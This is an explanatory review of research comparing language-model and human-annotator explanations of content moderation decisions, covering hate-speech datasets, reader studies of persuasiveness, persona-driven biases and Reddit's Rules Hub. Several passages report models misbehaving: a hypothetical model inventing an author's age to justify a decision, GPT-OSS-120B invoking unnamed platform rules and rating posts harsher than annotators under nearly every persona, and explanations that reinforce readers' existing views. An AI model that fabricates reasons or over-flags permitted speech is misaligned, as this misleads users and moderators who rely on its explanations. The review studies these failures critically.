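# How persuasive are language models' explanations of moderation decisions, and how do they compare with human annotators' explanations?

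## What is an explanation of a moderation decision?

Content moderation is deciding what may stay on a website where members of the public post. A person or a program judges whether a post breaks a rule or a law, and the site then removes the post, attaches a warning to it, or does nothing. A moderation decision is that judgment together with what the site does in response. An explanation is a written account of why the decision went that way. People used to write these explanations, if anyone did. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write them in any quantity, and since about 2023 researchers have been comparing them with explanations written by people.

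### One post and its readers

Suppose someone writes this on a town's discussion forum:

> Stuck behind another pensioner doing 20. They should all hand in their licences at seventy.

The forum has a rule against demeaning people for their age, race, religion or sex. A neighbour reports the post. A moderator (a person who enforces the site's rules), or a program doing the same job, labels it as breaking the rule. The forum removes the post and sends the author a notice. The author appeals, and a second moderator reviews the post from scratch.

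Most of these people could use a reason, but they need different ones. A moderator with three hundred posts in the queue wants to see quickly which words triggered the program. The author wants to know which rule the post broke and, probably, how to complain about slow drivers without breaking it again. In the European Union, the author has a legal right to a statement of reasons. The neighbour mostly needs a reason if the forum leaves the post up.

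Explanations can also be for bystanders, who come across a removed post and wonder what happened. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), a feed that reproduces Reddit's changelogs, has a small example from September 2026. Visitors to certain spam posts had seen only "Removed by Reddit", and the company began adding a message that the post came from an automated account and broke Rule 8.

### Highlights, paraphrases and sentences

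*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviewed 65 datasets in which people had explained the labels on a text or an image. These people, called annotators, are paid or recruited to label posts for a dataset, and they are usually not moderators. In research on hateful and offensive posts, their explanations come in three forms.

A *highlighted rationale* is a selection of words from the post itself. On the pensioner post, an annotator might mark "another pensioner" and "They should all". An *implied statement* is a short paraphrase of what the post conveys about a group, here something like "old people can't drive". A *free-text explanation* uses ordinary sentences: "The post treats one slow driver as proof that everyone over seventy is unfit to drive. The forum bars posts that demean people for their age." Of these three examples, only the last mentions the rule. A language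 model gives a free-text explanation if someone simply asks it why. The human explanations in the best-known datasets are mostly highlights and paraphrases, and how researchers collected them matters a good deal for any later comparison.

The highlights come from *HateXplain*, by Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), who gathered 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, and hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three workers classified each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. If the majority chose hate speech or offensive, two or three workers then highlighted words or phrases that could justify that label. They marked about 5.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) per post, and the average post had 23. Much of what they marked was blunt language of a kind that the pensioner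 post doesn't contain. The three most common content words in the hate-speech highlights, two of them slurs, appear in 30% of all the hateful posts.

Posts that the majority called normal got no highlights. Wiegreffe and Marasović, discussing a similar dataset of personal attacks, point out that a "no attack" label is justified by the absence of offensive content, which can't be highlighted. But this leaves HateXplain without any human reasons for letting a post stand, a decision moderators make all the time. According to a footnote in the paper, the researchers also tried to have the worker who had labelled a post do the highlighting, but could not always manage it, so some of the highlights are one person's reconstruction of another person's reasons. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn about this practice in general, because if the annotator is unsure of the label, the explanation is "at best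 a hypothesis and at worst a guess." *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still treats the dataset's highlights as the ground truth for explanations.

The Implicit Hate Corpus, also known as LatentHatred, supplied implied statements. In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) started from the Twitter accounts of American hate groups and looked for posts that avoid slurs and rely on irony, stereotype or hint. For each of 6,346 such posts, two annotators named the target group and wrote what the post implied about it, in a simple phrase on the pattern "GROUP are" or "GROUP do". They were not allowed to copy from the post. Before answering, they read on the form that an earlier stage had already categorised the tweet as implicit hate speech. The implied statements are very short. For a tweet that taunted Mexicans for coming to a white-majority country because they "couldn't build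 it", the annotator's full statement is "mexicans are incompetent".

ElSherief and colleagues hoped text like this would help moderators understand why a program had flagged a post, and that people who saw the implied meaning of their own post before publishing it might reconsider. But their annotators were not instructed to write for either group.

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) used a similar format, but its workers first judged the posts themselves. Three workers looked at each of 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, and decided whether the post could offend anyone, whether its author meant to offend, and whether it was sexual. Only workers who saw possible offence went on to the questions about groups, so one who thought the pensioner post harmless would have written nothing. If the post targeted a group, the worker named it and wrote down the stereotype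 the post referenced or implied, again in simple phrases and without copying. For the remark "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", the implied statement is that women are less qualified. Because the worker who wrote the phrase had also judged the post, the phrase is closer to an actual reason for the judgment.

None of the three projects asked annotators to cite a platform's rule, address the author, or persuade anyone. A researcher who later asks whether a model's polished paragraph is more convincing than an annotator's entry, such as "mexicans are incompetent", is comparing text that argues for a decision with an answer written to fill in a form.

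### Four questions about any explanation

When people call an explanation good they may be answering any of four questions.

- Do readers rate it well? Researchers ask them to score how convincing it is (rated persuasiveness), how reasonable (plausibility) or how fully it covers the relevant reasons (perceived completeness), usually on a scale of five or seven points.
- Does it change what readers think of the post? This is the verdict shift.
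- Is the decision it defends right?
- Is it faithful, meaning does it describe what actually caused the model's decision?

These can differ more easily than one might expect. Suppose the forum's moderators wrote their rule to cover this kind of sweeping remark, so removing the pensioner post is right.

A model leaves a post up and explains in a well-written paragraph that the author is criticising road policy, which the forum allows. Readers rate the explanation highly, but it doesn't change the minds of those who thought the post should be removed. It also omits the actual reason the model left the post up, which was that it contained no slur.

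Now suppose the model leaves the post up and explains in one sentence that the author is eighty-two and joking about himself. Readers rate this explanation as thin and unsupported, but it still changes their minds about the post, because people hear a joke differently when it is about the speaker's own group. Sap and colleagues asked their workers whether the speaker seemed to belong to the targeted group for much the same reason. But the model made up the author's age, so the explanation that changed readers' minds is false, and the decision is still wrong.

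A correct decision can come with a bad explanation. Suppose a forum correctly removes a post but gives "harassment of another member" as the reason. The post mentions no other member, so nobody finds the explanation convincing or changes their mind because of it. The model actually flagged the post because it contained the word "pensioner", and it would also have flagged a post about pensioner discounts at the cinema.

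An explanation can be faithful without being persuasive. For example, the log entry for a post that a model wrongly left up might be "score 0.31, threshold 0.50, no listed slur". This is accurate, but readers dislike it and don't find it persuasive.

Something similar happens with real models. In tests by Mathew and colleagues, the most accurate model got 69.8% of labels right, and a simpler one got 62.9%. But the words the simpler model weighted most heavily matched the human highlights better, scoring 0.51 on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap, against 0.41 for the more accurate model. Researchers in this area usually use overlap with human highlights as a proxy for plausibility. As DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) point out in *ERASER*, a set of benchmark tests for explanations, this overlap does not establish that the model relied on those words, so faithfulness has to be tested separately.

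Researchers usually judge whether a decision is right by comparing it with the annotators' label, but annotators disagree and make mistakes. Pairs of workers on Social Bias Frames agreed 76% of the time on whether a post was offensive. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model that disagreed with HateXplain's label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with a background in hate speech detection reviewed those 597 posts and judged the label problematic in 335 of them, or about 17% of the whole test set. That figure could miss bad labels that the model shared, because they reviewed only the disagreements. It could also be too high, because they could in effect see the model's answer, which may have inclined them to fault the label. Even if it is much too high, a decision that matches the human label is not necessarily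 correct.

### Two meanings of "comprehensiveness"

One word causes avoidable confusion here. Some authors who survey readers use "comprehensiveness" for what this subject otherwise calls perceived completeness: how fully readers think an explanation covers the relevant reasons. In the technical literature the comprehensiveness score is a subtraction. DeYoung and colleagues take the model's confidence in its chosen label for the full post, delete the words cited as the reason, and measure the confidence again:

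comprehensiveness score = confidence(full post) − confidence(post without the cited words)

Suppose a model is 90% confident that the pensioner post breaks the rule, and cites the second sentence. Without that sentence, its confidence in the same label drops to 35%. The score is the difference, 0.55, which suggests the sentence mattered. If confidence had dropped only to 88%, the score would be 0.02, and the model was probably relying on something else.

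The two measures are unrelated, because the subtraction involves no readers and the readers in a survey never see the model's confidence. A valid highlight can still do badly on the subtraction. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a text in which "great" appears twice and the annotator marks it once. The marked "great" is enough of a reason for a human, but the model can still use the other one after the marked one is removed.

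### Reddit's Rules Hub

Decisions made by older moderation software needed little explanation. A keyword filter removes a post because it contains a word on a list, and anyone with the list can check. A language model that applies a written rule makes a judgment, and platforms are leaving more of these judgments to language models. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, notes that Meta announced in January 2025 that language models would give a second opinion on some content, and that TikTok said in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems.

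Reddit is the clearest current case because its model applies rules that ordinary users wrote. Volunteer moderators run the site's more than 100,000 communities, and their main tool has been Automod, which looks for words and patterns. In August 2026 the company opened up Rules Hub, which uses a language model to judge whether a post or comment goes against the "intent" of a community's rule. Moderators still write the rules. According to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026), moderators from more than 700 communities had tested the tool, its use is optional, and Reddit did not consider it ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that Rules Hub and two companion tools will eventually replace the enforcement side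 of Automod.

Moderators choose what happens when content triggers a rule. Reddit, quoted by Social Media Today, lists the options as "send to queue, filter, or remove". If moderators choose "remove", a model can take down the pensioner post before any human has seen it.

Moderators can read a reason, at least in some form. In its changelog of 12 August, as reproduced by Releasebot, Reddit invites them to "review audit logs to understand why a rule triggered", but doesn't specify whether an entry contains a sentence from the model or just the rule that fired. In the changelogs through early November, Reddit doesn't describe Rules Hub giving authors a model-written reason. The closest feature is a limited test, announced on 8 October, of automatic notices telling authors that a moderator has manually removed their post. Those notices "won't provide a removal reason", and the test excludes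 removals by Automod.

Reddit has a separate feature that might show a model's reasoning to a post's author. In March 2026, it announced AI-suggested removal reasons among other new tools for moderators (PiunikaWeb, 2026). If the pensioner post's author receives such a suggestion, a moderator has presumably accepted it and sent it on.

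## How do model explanations differ from annotators' explanations?

In one post in the Implicit Hate Corpus, the writer asks whether "identitarianism", a name that part of the far right uses for itself, has a better future than the "alt right" label, and adds that a group called Identity Evropa seems to be heading that way. The annotator wrote that the post implies "non-white people are enemies". In *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2023) gave the post to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They told it to answer yes or no on whether the post was implicitly hateful, and to explain why in one sentence. They collected three answers, each with a different verdict.

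One of ChatGPT's three answers was yes, because the post discusses a white supremacist group and promotes "a white-centric future". Another was no, because the post only compares two ideologies and asks for opinions. The third was that the matter is unclear, because Identity Evropa is known for racist views but the post itself contains nothing hateful. The explanations are 21 to 39 words long. Two of them mention what kind of group Identity Evropa is, which the annotator left out. Without that fact, a reader who has never heard of the group can't see how the post implies that "non-white people are enemies".

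Much of this contrast comes from the instructions. The annotator was filling in a form that already classed the tweet as implicit hate, so there was no room for doubt and no call to defend the label. ChatGPT had to reach a verdict and then justify it, so it had something to hedge about. Huang and colleagues didn't ask any people to write a one-sentence justification of their own, which would have been the fairer comparison. Hedging was also less common than this example suggests. After they averaged the three answers for each post, only 13 of 795 posts came out as uncertain. (This one would be among them, since a yes, a no and an "unclear" cancel out.)

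### The steps annotators skip

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *HARE*, argued that annotators' explanations have gaps that a model can fill. Their clearest example is a joke from Social Bias Frames, "How dark is my humour? It picks cotton", for which the annotator wrote the implied statement "black folks are slaves". To connect the two, a reader has to take "dark" as a reference to skin and know that enslaved Black Americans picked cotton. The annotator presumably knew both things but didn't write them down.

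Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, write out the missing steps. In one prompt, they asked it to decide whether a post was offensive and explain its answer step by step. In another, they also gave it the annotators' target group and implied statement and asked it to explain how the post led to them. They then trained smaller models on these explanations. The large version of Flan-T5, a small language model from Google, classified 81.7% of Social Bias Frames posts correctly after training on labels alone. Adding the annotators' text raised that to 83.5%, and using GPT-3.5's text instead raised it to about 85%. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, GPT-3.5's text had a smaller advantage over the annotators' text, at most 1.4 percentage points.

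So the extra steps seem to carry information, at least for a program that is learning to classify posts. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-3.5 wrote four or eight versions of its reasoning for each post, so the small models may have improved just from seeing more varied text. The researchers also discarded any explanation whose verdict disagreed with the dataset's label. They used GPT-4 rather than human readers to grade the explanations' quality, and they acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to prefer longer text.

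A step-by-step explanation can also differ from the annotators' on whom a post targets. Another joke in the dataset asks why so many white people own pets, and answers that they can't own people any more. The annotators wrote "black people are inferior" and "black people should be slaves". GPT-3.5 wrote about 90 words, in numbered steps followed by a verdict. It explained the reference to slavery, then called the joke offensive because it spreads a "harmful stereotype about white people" and makes light of a painful history. Yang and colleagues describe this as a more detailed explanation that picks up the hateful nuances towards both groups, but GPT-3.5's text never mentions Black people. The difference in length makes it easy to miss that the explanations differ on whom the joke targets. GPT-3.5's reading is arguably the more natural one.

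The background that models add can also be doubtful. One of the trained models, explaining a joke about women, Cuban cigars and a burlap sack, called the sack an allusion to a past American sex trafficking scandal, as if there had been a single well-known one. Yang and colleagues count this as a success because, in their view, the model understood the historical context, but the explanation reads more like a guess. An annotator's three-word phrase doesn't include background that could be wrong in this way.

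None of these texts cites a platform's rule. The annotators' phrases mostly restate what the post conveys, though one of those for the cigar joke appeals to harm ("trivializes harm to victims"). GPT-3.5's explanations often mention harms such as stereotypes, insensitivity and making light of suffering. Newer models sometimes appeal to rules they haven't been given. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a remark that white South Africans "look corporate in their swimming costumes". The model was instructed to answer as a person with higher education. It wrote in its reasoning that "Many platforms treat this as hate content", without naming any, and classified the remark as hate speech.

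Length also varies widely between models. In the same tests, with the same higher-education persona, Mistral-Medium's reasoning averaged 65 words and Qwen3-32B's averaged 315. These were working notes rather than explanations for a reader, but the difference makes it hard to give a typical length for model-written reasons.

### Which words they mark

Highlights allow a closer comparison because people and models both have to pick words from the post. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) compared the words that three annotators per language marked as hateful in Hindi, Telugu and English posts with the words that several language models chose.

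Rehman and colleagues' main example is a Hindi comment that they translate as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." The annotator marked the word for dogs, the verb for barking, and the idiom for feeling offended, which in Hindi refers to chilli. GPT-3.5, Llama-3.1 and Mistral all identified the word for dogs but missed the verb and the idiom. Rehman and colleagues attribute this to models overlooking the culture behind languages with little training data.

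The overall scores don't fit that explanation very well. The table shows how much each model's wording overlaps with the annotators', from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (an exact match).

| Model | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Mistral | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Missed idioms, like the chilli one, are probably only one kind of miss among many. If they were the main problem, every model should do best in English, but only GPT-4o did. Llama-3.1 did best in Telugu and worst in English. Some of its Telugu score may be luck, since the Telugu comments average six or seven words and the annotators' highlights average three, so even random marking would often match some of the highlighted words. The overlap between the models' and annotators' highlights is modest in all three languages.

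A model can match the words annotators marked more closely than another model does and still classify fewer posts correctly. Llama-3.1 had the highest overlap of the three models on the Hindi posts but classified only 52% of them correctly. Mistral had slightly lower overlap and classified 72% correctly.

Models also mark words in posts they judge to be normal. GPT-OSS-120B, in the role of a right-wing person, judged the swimming-costume remark normal. Its instructions still required a list of words, so it reasoned that it should include "white". A reader who saw only the highlight would take that word as evidence against the post.

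### Three annotators, three highlights

All these overlap scores depend on having one human highlight to match, and Rehman and colleagues needed several rounds of annotation to get one. In the early rounds, their annotators agreed only moderately to substantially (61–80%), so the researchers held more guidance sessions and had them mark the data again until chance-corrected agreement reached 0.81–0.85. This is sensible if the aim is consistent training data, but it also means that the final highlights partly reflect what the annotators learned to mark.

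Without that coaching, people's explanations differ more. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a HateXplain post that calls supporters of illegal immigration and Islamic refugees "idiot liberal progressives and globalists". Two annotators labelled it hate speech and one labelled it offensive. All three marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists", but only the one who chose "offensive" marked "idiot", "culture" and "refugees". A majority vote drops those three words, so a model that marks "idiot" loses points even though one annotator marked it too.

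Muscato and colleagues report how common such splits are with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement that allows for luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that the annotators always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. If random labelling would make two annotators disagree on 50 posts out of 100, an alpha of 0.42 would mean that they actually disagree on 29, and an alpha of 0.75 that they disagree on 12 or 13.

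For HateXplain, agreement (alpha) is 0.42 on the labels and 0.49 on the highlights. For HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, it is 0.75 and 0.62. HateBRXplain had two experts choosing between two labels, while HateXplain had three crowd workers choosing between three. Both differences probably raise agreement in the Brazilian data, so the higher scores don't show that Brazilians agree more about offence. Even the two experts differed noticeably over which words mattered, and more than they did over the labels.

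Muscato and colleagues propose scoring models against the full range of annotators' answers instead of a single majority answer. For the immigration post, the label would stay as two-thirds hate speech and one-third offensive, and a model would score well if its probabilities came close to that split. Each word would be weighted by the share of annotators who marked it: 1 for "islamic", 0.67 for "liberal", and 0.33 for "idiot". A model would score better if it ranked the heavily marked words above the rest. The paper would report these graded scores alongside the usual majority-based ones, with separate scores for faithfulness and for how concise the highlight is, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

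They tried this on BERT models, which are older and much smaller than chatbots and don't write explanations. Training on graded labels and highlights generally helped. On HateXplain, however, they found no statistically reliable difference between the majority-based scores and the graded ones, so the practical gain for English is unproven. A better argument for the proposal is that one annotator in three thought the word "idiot" was part of the reason.

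### Where the biases come from

Some of this disagreement follows from who the annotators are. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 annotators who had given their age, gender, religion and other traits. For each trait, the researchers compared how annotators with and without it labelled the same posts, separately for each group that the posts attacked. They use "bias" to mean a systematic difference between two sets of annotators, and don't assume that either set is right.

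Annotators' judgments differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations of annotator trait and target group. Teenagers and young adults tended to see less hate than other annotators, and middle-aged and older people saw more. Transgender women were more likely than others to flag posts attacking gay, lesbian and bisexual people. Sharing a trait with the target had a milder effect than one might expect. Of 29 groups, 16 judged attacks on their own group differently from outsiders, and 10 of those 16 judged them more severely.

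Giorgi and colleagues then had Solar, a small open model, label the same posts in the role of each annotator, with that person's traits in the prompt. Only 65 of the 1,950 combinations now showed a significant difference. In 36 combinations both the people and the model showed a bias, but the strength and direction of their biases were essentially unrelated (a correlation of −0.105). For example, Solar under-reported hate against bisexual people when playing a Christian, compared with its other roles.

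The difference between 65 and 900 can't establish that models are less biased than people, because the method compares the model only with itself in other roles. If a model is too harsh in every role, the method finds no difference. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues found this kind of harshness in newer models. They ran three models on 500 HateXplain posts under 21 personas, such as "Muslim" or "15-year-old", and on average all three rated posts as more severe than the annotators had, whichever persona they used. GPT-OSS-120B reclassified more than half of the merely offensive posts as hate speech under almost every persona. The researchers attribute this to safety training. A company's choices about what its model should refuse or condemn may influence the model's judgments much as upbringing influences an annotator's.

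Political personas have a stronger effect. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 200,000 invented personas and had the models take the Political Compass Test in those roles. The test is a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. For each model, they selected 400 personas from the extremes and had the model classify harmful content in those roles. Overall accuracy barely changed, so checking it alone would miss the personas' effect. Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, scored 80.8% with no persona and 81.3% with one.

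The differences appeared in what the models flagged. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 36.7% of posts as hate speech when it played people on the libertarian left, and 31.5% when it played the authoritarian right. Civelli and colleagues also tested 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all labelled hateful in the dataset. Llama-3.1-70B caught more of the attacks on each side when it played that side. It caught 61% of the attacks on left-wingers with left-wing personas and 41% with right-wing ones. For attacks on right-wingers, the figures were 63% and 76%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B didn't show this pattern and flagged more in every left-wing role.

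These results are compatible with the small effect of roles on Solar, because Civelli and colleagues deliberately chose extreme personas and found the sharpest splits on political posts. Political outlook also divided personas most in the tests by Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues. Mistral-Medium's personas agreed on labels with an alpha of at least 0.83 within every other category, but only 0.57 within politics. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) reports that a model's hate speech judgments also vary with the Myers-Briggs personality type in the prompt.

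Giving a model a persona doesn't make it explain decisions the way the imitated group does. On HateXplain, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues found that no persona significantly improved any model's match with the words human annotators highlighted, and several made it worse. They also used two datasets, one of film reviews and one of common-sense questions, in which the annotators who highlighted words were of known age and ethnicity. Personas that matched a group's age and ethnicity brought the models no closer to that group's highlights. With or without personas, the models' highlights were closest to those of older white annotators.

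A model's writing style changes much more readily with the persona it is asked to play. On a common readability scale, where higher scores mean easier reading, Mistral-Medium's reasoning scored 87 when it played someone with no formal education and 28 when it played someone with a higher education. So a platform could easily make a model's reasons sound as though they came from a particular community, even if the model hadn't identified what people in that community would point to.

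### Can a model predict that people will disagree?

A model might do better on contested posts if it could tell that they are contested. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to estimate what share of annotators would give a post a certain label. The data included Gab posts, emotion labels and ratings of chatbot answers. The researchers compared ordinary chat models, the same models told to reason step by step, and "reasoning models" of the DeepSeek-R1 family, trained on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

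On items where at least a third of annotators sided with the minority, step-by-step reasoning brought the chat models' estimates closer to the real split in 70% of comparisons. The reasoning models did worse on these items, beating the chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Forcing the reasoning models to reason for longer rarely made a significant difference.

For hate speech alone, the effects are small. On the contested Gab posts, in tests without worked examples, the average estimate was off by 23 percentage points for chat models that answered directly, 21 for those that reasoned first, and 22 for the reasoning models. On Gab posts chosen at random, the reasoning models did slightly better than the other two groups. Errors of about 20 points were normal for all of them, and a model that estimates a 40% minority as 20% has missed most of what matters about the post. DeBERTa, a small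 classifier that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human labels, was better than any of the language models at predicting which of the random Gab posts would divide people, but it had no such advantage on the contested posts.

To see why the reasoning models struggled, Ni and colleagues read 40 posts on which DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart had given different estimates. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guideline and assumed that everyone would apply it the same way. The chat model gave more attention to the different backgrounds annotators might have, although the researchers had given both models the same instructions to consider those backgrounds. The sample is small, and the researchers suggest only tentatively that the cause is training on mathematics and code, which rewards a model for finding the one right answer.

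## Do readers rate model explanations above human ones?

Readers who see both model and human explanations usually find the model's clearer and sometimes more persuasive. The differences are mostly small, though, and depend heavily on which human text the researchers used for comparison.

Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT judge and explain 795 implicitly hateful tweets in January 2023, and they also ran two studies with readers. For the first, they randomly selected 100 of the tweets and recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a tweet with one explanation, either the annotator's implied statement or one of ChatGPT's three answers. Three workers scored each explanation from 1 to 7 for clarity and for informativeness, meaning how relevant it was to explaining why someone would consider the tweet hateful. Research assistants then reviewed the scores and settled disputed cases.

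ChatGPT averaged 5.39 for clarity and the annotators 4.68, a statistically significant gap. On informativeness there was no significant difference (p = 0.49).

The clarity result isn't surprising, since a full sentence is usually clearer than "non-white people are enemies". ChatGPT tied on informativeness even though it was probably at a disadvantage. It had failed to identify a fifth of the 795 tweets as hateful, and the researchers picked its answers at random. Some workers were therefore probably rating how well an explanation showed that a tweet was hateful when the explanation actually said the tweet was harmless.

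Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gives "more comprehensive illustrations" than the annotators. But they didn't ask anyone about completeness, and ChatGPT and the annotators scored about the same on informativeness, the closest thing they measured.

### The 159 disputed tweets

ChatGPT agreed with the dataset's label on 636 tweets (80%), called 146 not hateful and was uncertain about 13. To study persuasion, Huang and colleagues asked workers whether each of the 159 disputed tweets was hateful. Some workers saw only the tweet, some saw it with ChatGPT's explanation, and some saw it with the annotator's implied statement. Each tweet's score was the average of three answers, with "yes" counted as +1, "no" as −1 and "not sure" as 0.

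| What workers saw | Average score | Change from tweet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet alone | −0.41 | |
| Tweet and ChatGPT's explanation | −0.52 | −0.11 |
| Tweet and annotator's implied statement | +0.29 | +0.70 |

If nobody had answered "not sure", these averages would mean that about 30% of answers called the tweets hateful when readers saw no explanation, 24% when they saw ChatGPT's and 65% when they saw the annotator's.

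The annotators' phrases moved workers more than six times as far as ChatGPT's explanations did. ChatGPT had less room, because workers already leaned its way and the average couldn't fall below −1. But its explanations still covered less than a fifth of the distance open to them (0.11 of 0.59), while the annotators' phrases covered half of theirs (0.70 of 1.41). Huang and colleagues instead treat an average's distance from zero as a sign of how convinced people were. They call the human text "not as convincing as the other two cases" because its average was 0.29 from zero, compared with 0.41 and 0.52. How far an explanation moved people is a better measure of persuasion, since workers in one of those other two cases saw no explanation.

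For all 159 tweets, the annotator's phrase presented the tweet as hateful, while ChatGPT's explanation argued that it wasn't or that the matter was unclear. Because the two texts defended different verdicts, this result doesn't show that the annotators were better at persuading. A worker who reads "non-white people are enemies" next to a vague tweet learns that somebody took it as an attack, and may infer that this is the expected answer. ChatGPT's explanations mostly matched what workers already thought. In a fair test, both texts would defend the same verdict. Huang and colleagues could have run one on 636 other tweets, but they didn't use those for this study.

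The paper also reports that ChatGPT's shift of 0.11 is highly significant, with t(316) = −13.75, but a shift of that size can't produce a t value that large with scores of this kind. A t value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, which is roughly how much that difference would vary by chance. The 316 fits a comparison of two sets of 159 tweets (159 + 159 − 2).

Each score averages three answers worth +1, 0 or −1, so it has to be a multiple of one third, and no single tweet can score −0.41. The most tightly packed set of scores with that average has 77% of tweets at −1/3 and 23% at −2/3, for a standard deviation of 0.140. For an average of −0.52, the tightest split is 44% and 56%, with a standard deviation of 0.165. The smallest possible standard error is therefore

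√((0.140² + 0.165²) ÷ 159) ≈ 0.0172

and the largest possible t value, ignoring its sign, is 0.11 ÷ 0.0172, or about 6.4. Rounding in the published averages could raise that to about 7, still only half of what the paper reports.

The reported t value of 13.75 probably belongs to one of the comparisons with the human text, where the gaps are 0.70 and 0.81. Either gap would give that value if the scores had a standard deviation of about half a point, which is plausible. With that much spread, ChatGPT's shift of 0.11 would have a t value of around 2, near the usual threshold for significance. This is weak evidence for Huang and colleagues' warning that ChatGPT's explanations reinforce what readers already think and could mislead them when ChatGPT is wrong, though the warning may be true.

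### ChatGPT against human experts

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection*, though on rumours instead of rule-breaking. They built a system that judges whether a rumour is true from how people reply to it, and used ChatGPT to explain whether each reply supports, denies or questions the rumour. To check these explanations, they took 10 rumours and had six annotators rate ChatGPT's explanations and human experts' explanations of the same material on five-point scales.

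| | ChatGPT | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 4.12 | 3.67 |
| Informativeness | 4.13 | 3.81 |
| Soundness | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Readability | 4.35 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 3.76 | 4.16 |

The annotators found ChatGPT's text clearly more persuasive but only slightly sounder. Yang, Ma and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT picks up contextual details more precisely than people do. Length may also explain the difference, since they describe its explanations as often "overly lengthy", and a longer text has room for more reasons. In one error they analyse, ChatGPT wrote that users supported a rumour when they were asking for evidence of it.

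The exact figures don't mean much, because the comparison used only 10 rumours and six raters and had no significance test. But the raters scored the model's explanations higher, and this is the only one of these comparisons in which people rated how persuasive explanations of online posts were and the human text was a real attempt to explain something.

### How much of the difference is the writing?

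A Radboud University thesis, *Trust and Usefulness of Extractive Rationales* (2025), compared human and model explanations that consisted only of highlighted words, with no written reasoning. The 211 participants read tweets that might or might not be about a disaster, and each saw highlights chosen either by people or by a language model. Trust didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Both found that the highlights fitted the labels fairly well and were moderately useful.

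A null result doesn't prove that model and human highlights are equally good, and whether a tweet reports a flood is less contentious than whether it is hateful. Still, the model's advantage disappeared when the explanations were highlights, which can't benefit from fluent writing.

The opposite test keeps the content and changes the wording. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) had people compare passages of scientific writing with rewrites by a language model told to improve them. Readers tended to prefer the rewrites, most strongly for being clear and exciting. They were split on trustworthiness and authenticity, with some clearly favouring the human originals and others the rewrites. The rewrites added no new reasons or evidence, so readers can prefer model prose for its wording alone.

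Differences in fluency make comparisons with annotators' phrases hard to interpret, but readers don't always prefer the more fluent text. In *Tox-BART*, Yadav, Masud and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write implied statements like the annotators'. Human evaluators judged its explanations more precise than those of GPT-3.5, which was given no examples.

### Fifteen AI researchers lose confidence

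Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) got a much worse reaction to model-written explanations in *Is Explanation All You Need?* They recruited 15 AI researchers, partly through reading groups, and first asked them how useful and how trustworthy a system would be if it explained its classifications instead of only giving them. The participants then had an hour to work through examples from a pool of 70 posts from HateXplain and the Implicit Hate Corpus, with explanations by several models, before answering the same two questions again.

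After participants saw the examples, their usefulness ratings fell by 47.78% on average, and their trustworthiness ratings by 64.32%. More than half had given the top score for usefulness beforehand, but the most common score afterwards was the second-worst.

The reported 64% fall in trustworthiness is hard to reconcile with a scale from 1 to 5. The most common ratings beforehand were 4 and 3. A 64% fall from 4 would leave an average of about 1.4, which would require more than half of the group to give the lowest score, but the reported share is "above 30%". The numbers would fit better if the researchers had scored the scale from 0 to 4. Trust fell sharply in either case, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

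This finding can be reconciled with the studies in which readers liked ChatGPT's explanations, because Di Bonaventura and colleagues measured disappointment, which depends on what people expected. Their participants had high hopes for explanations in general, then saw some bad ones. Huang and colleagues' workers scored individual texts and never said what they had expected.

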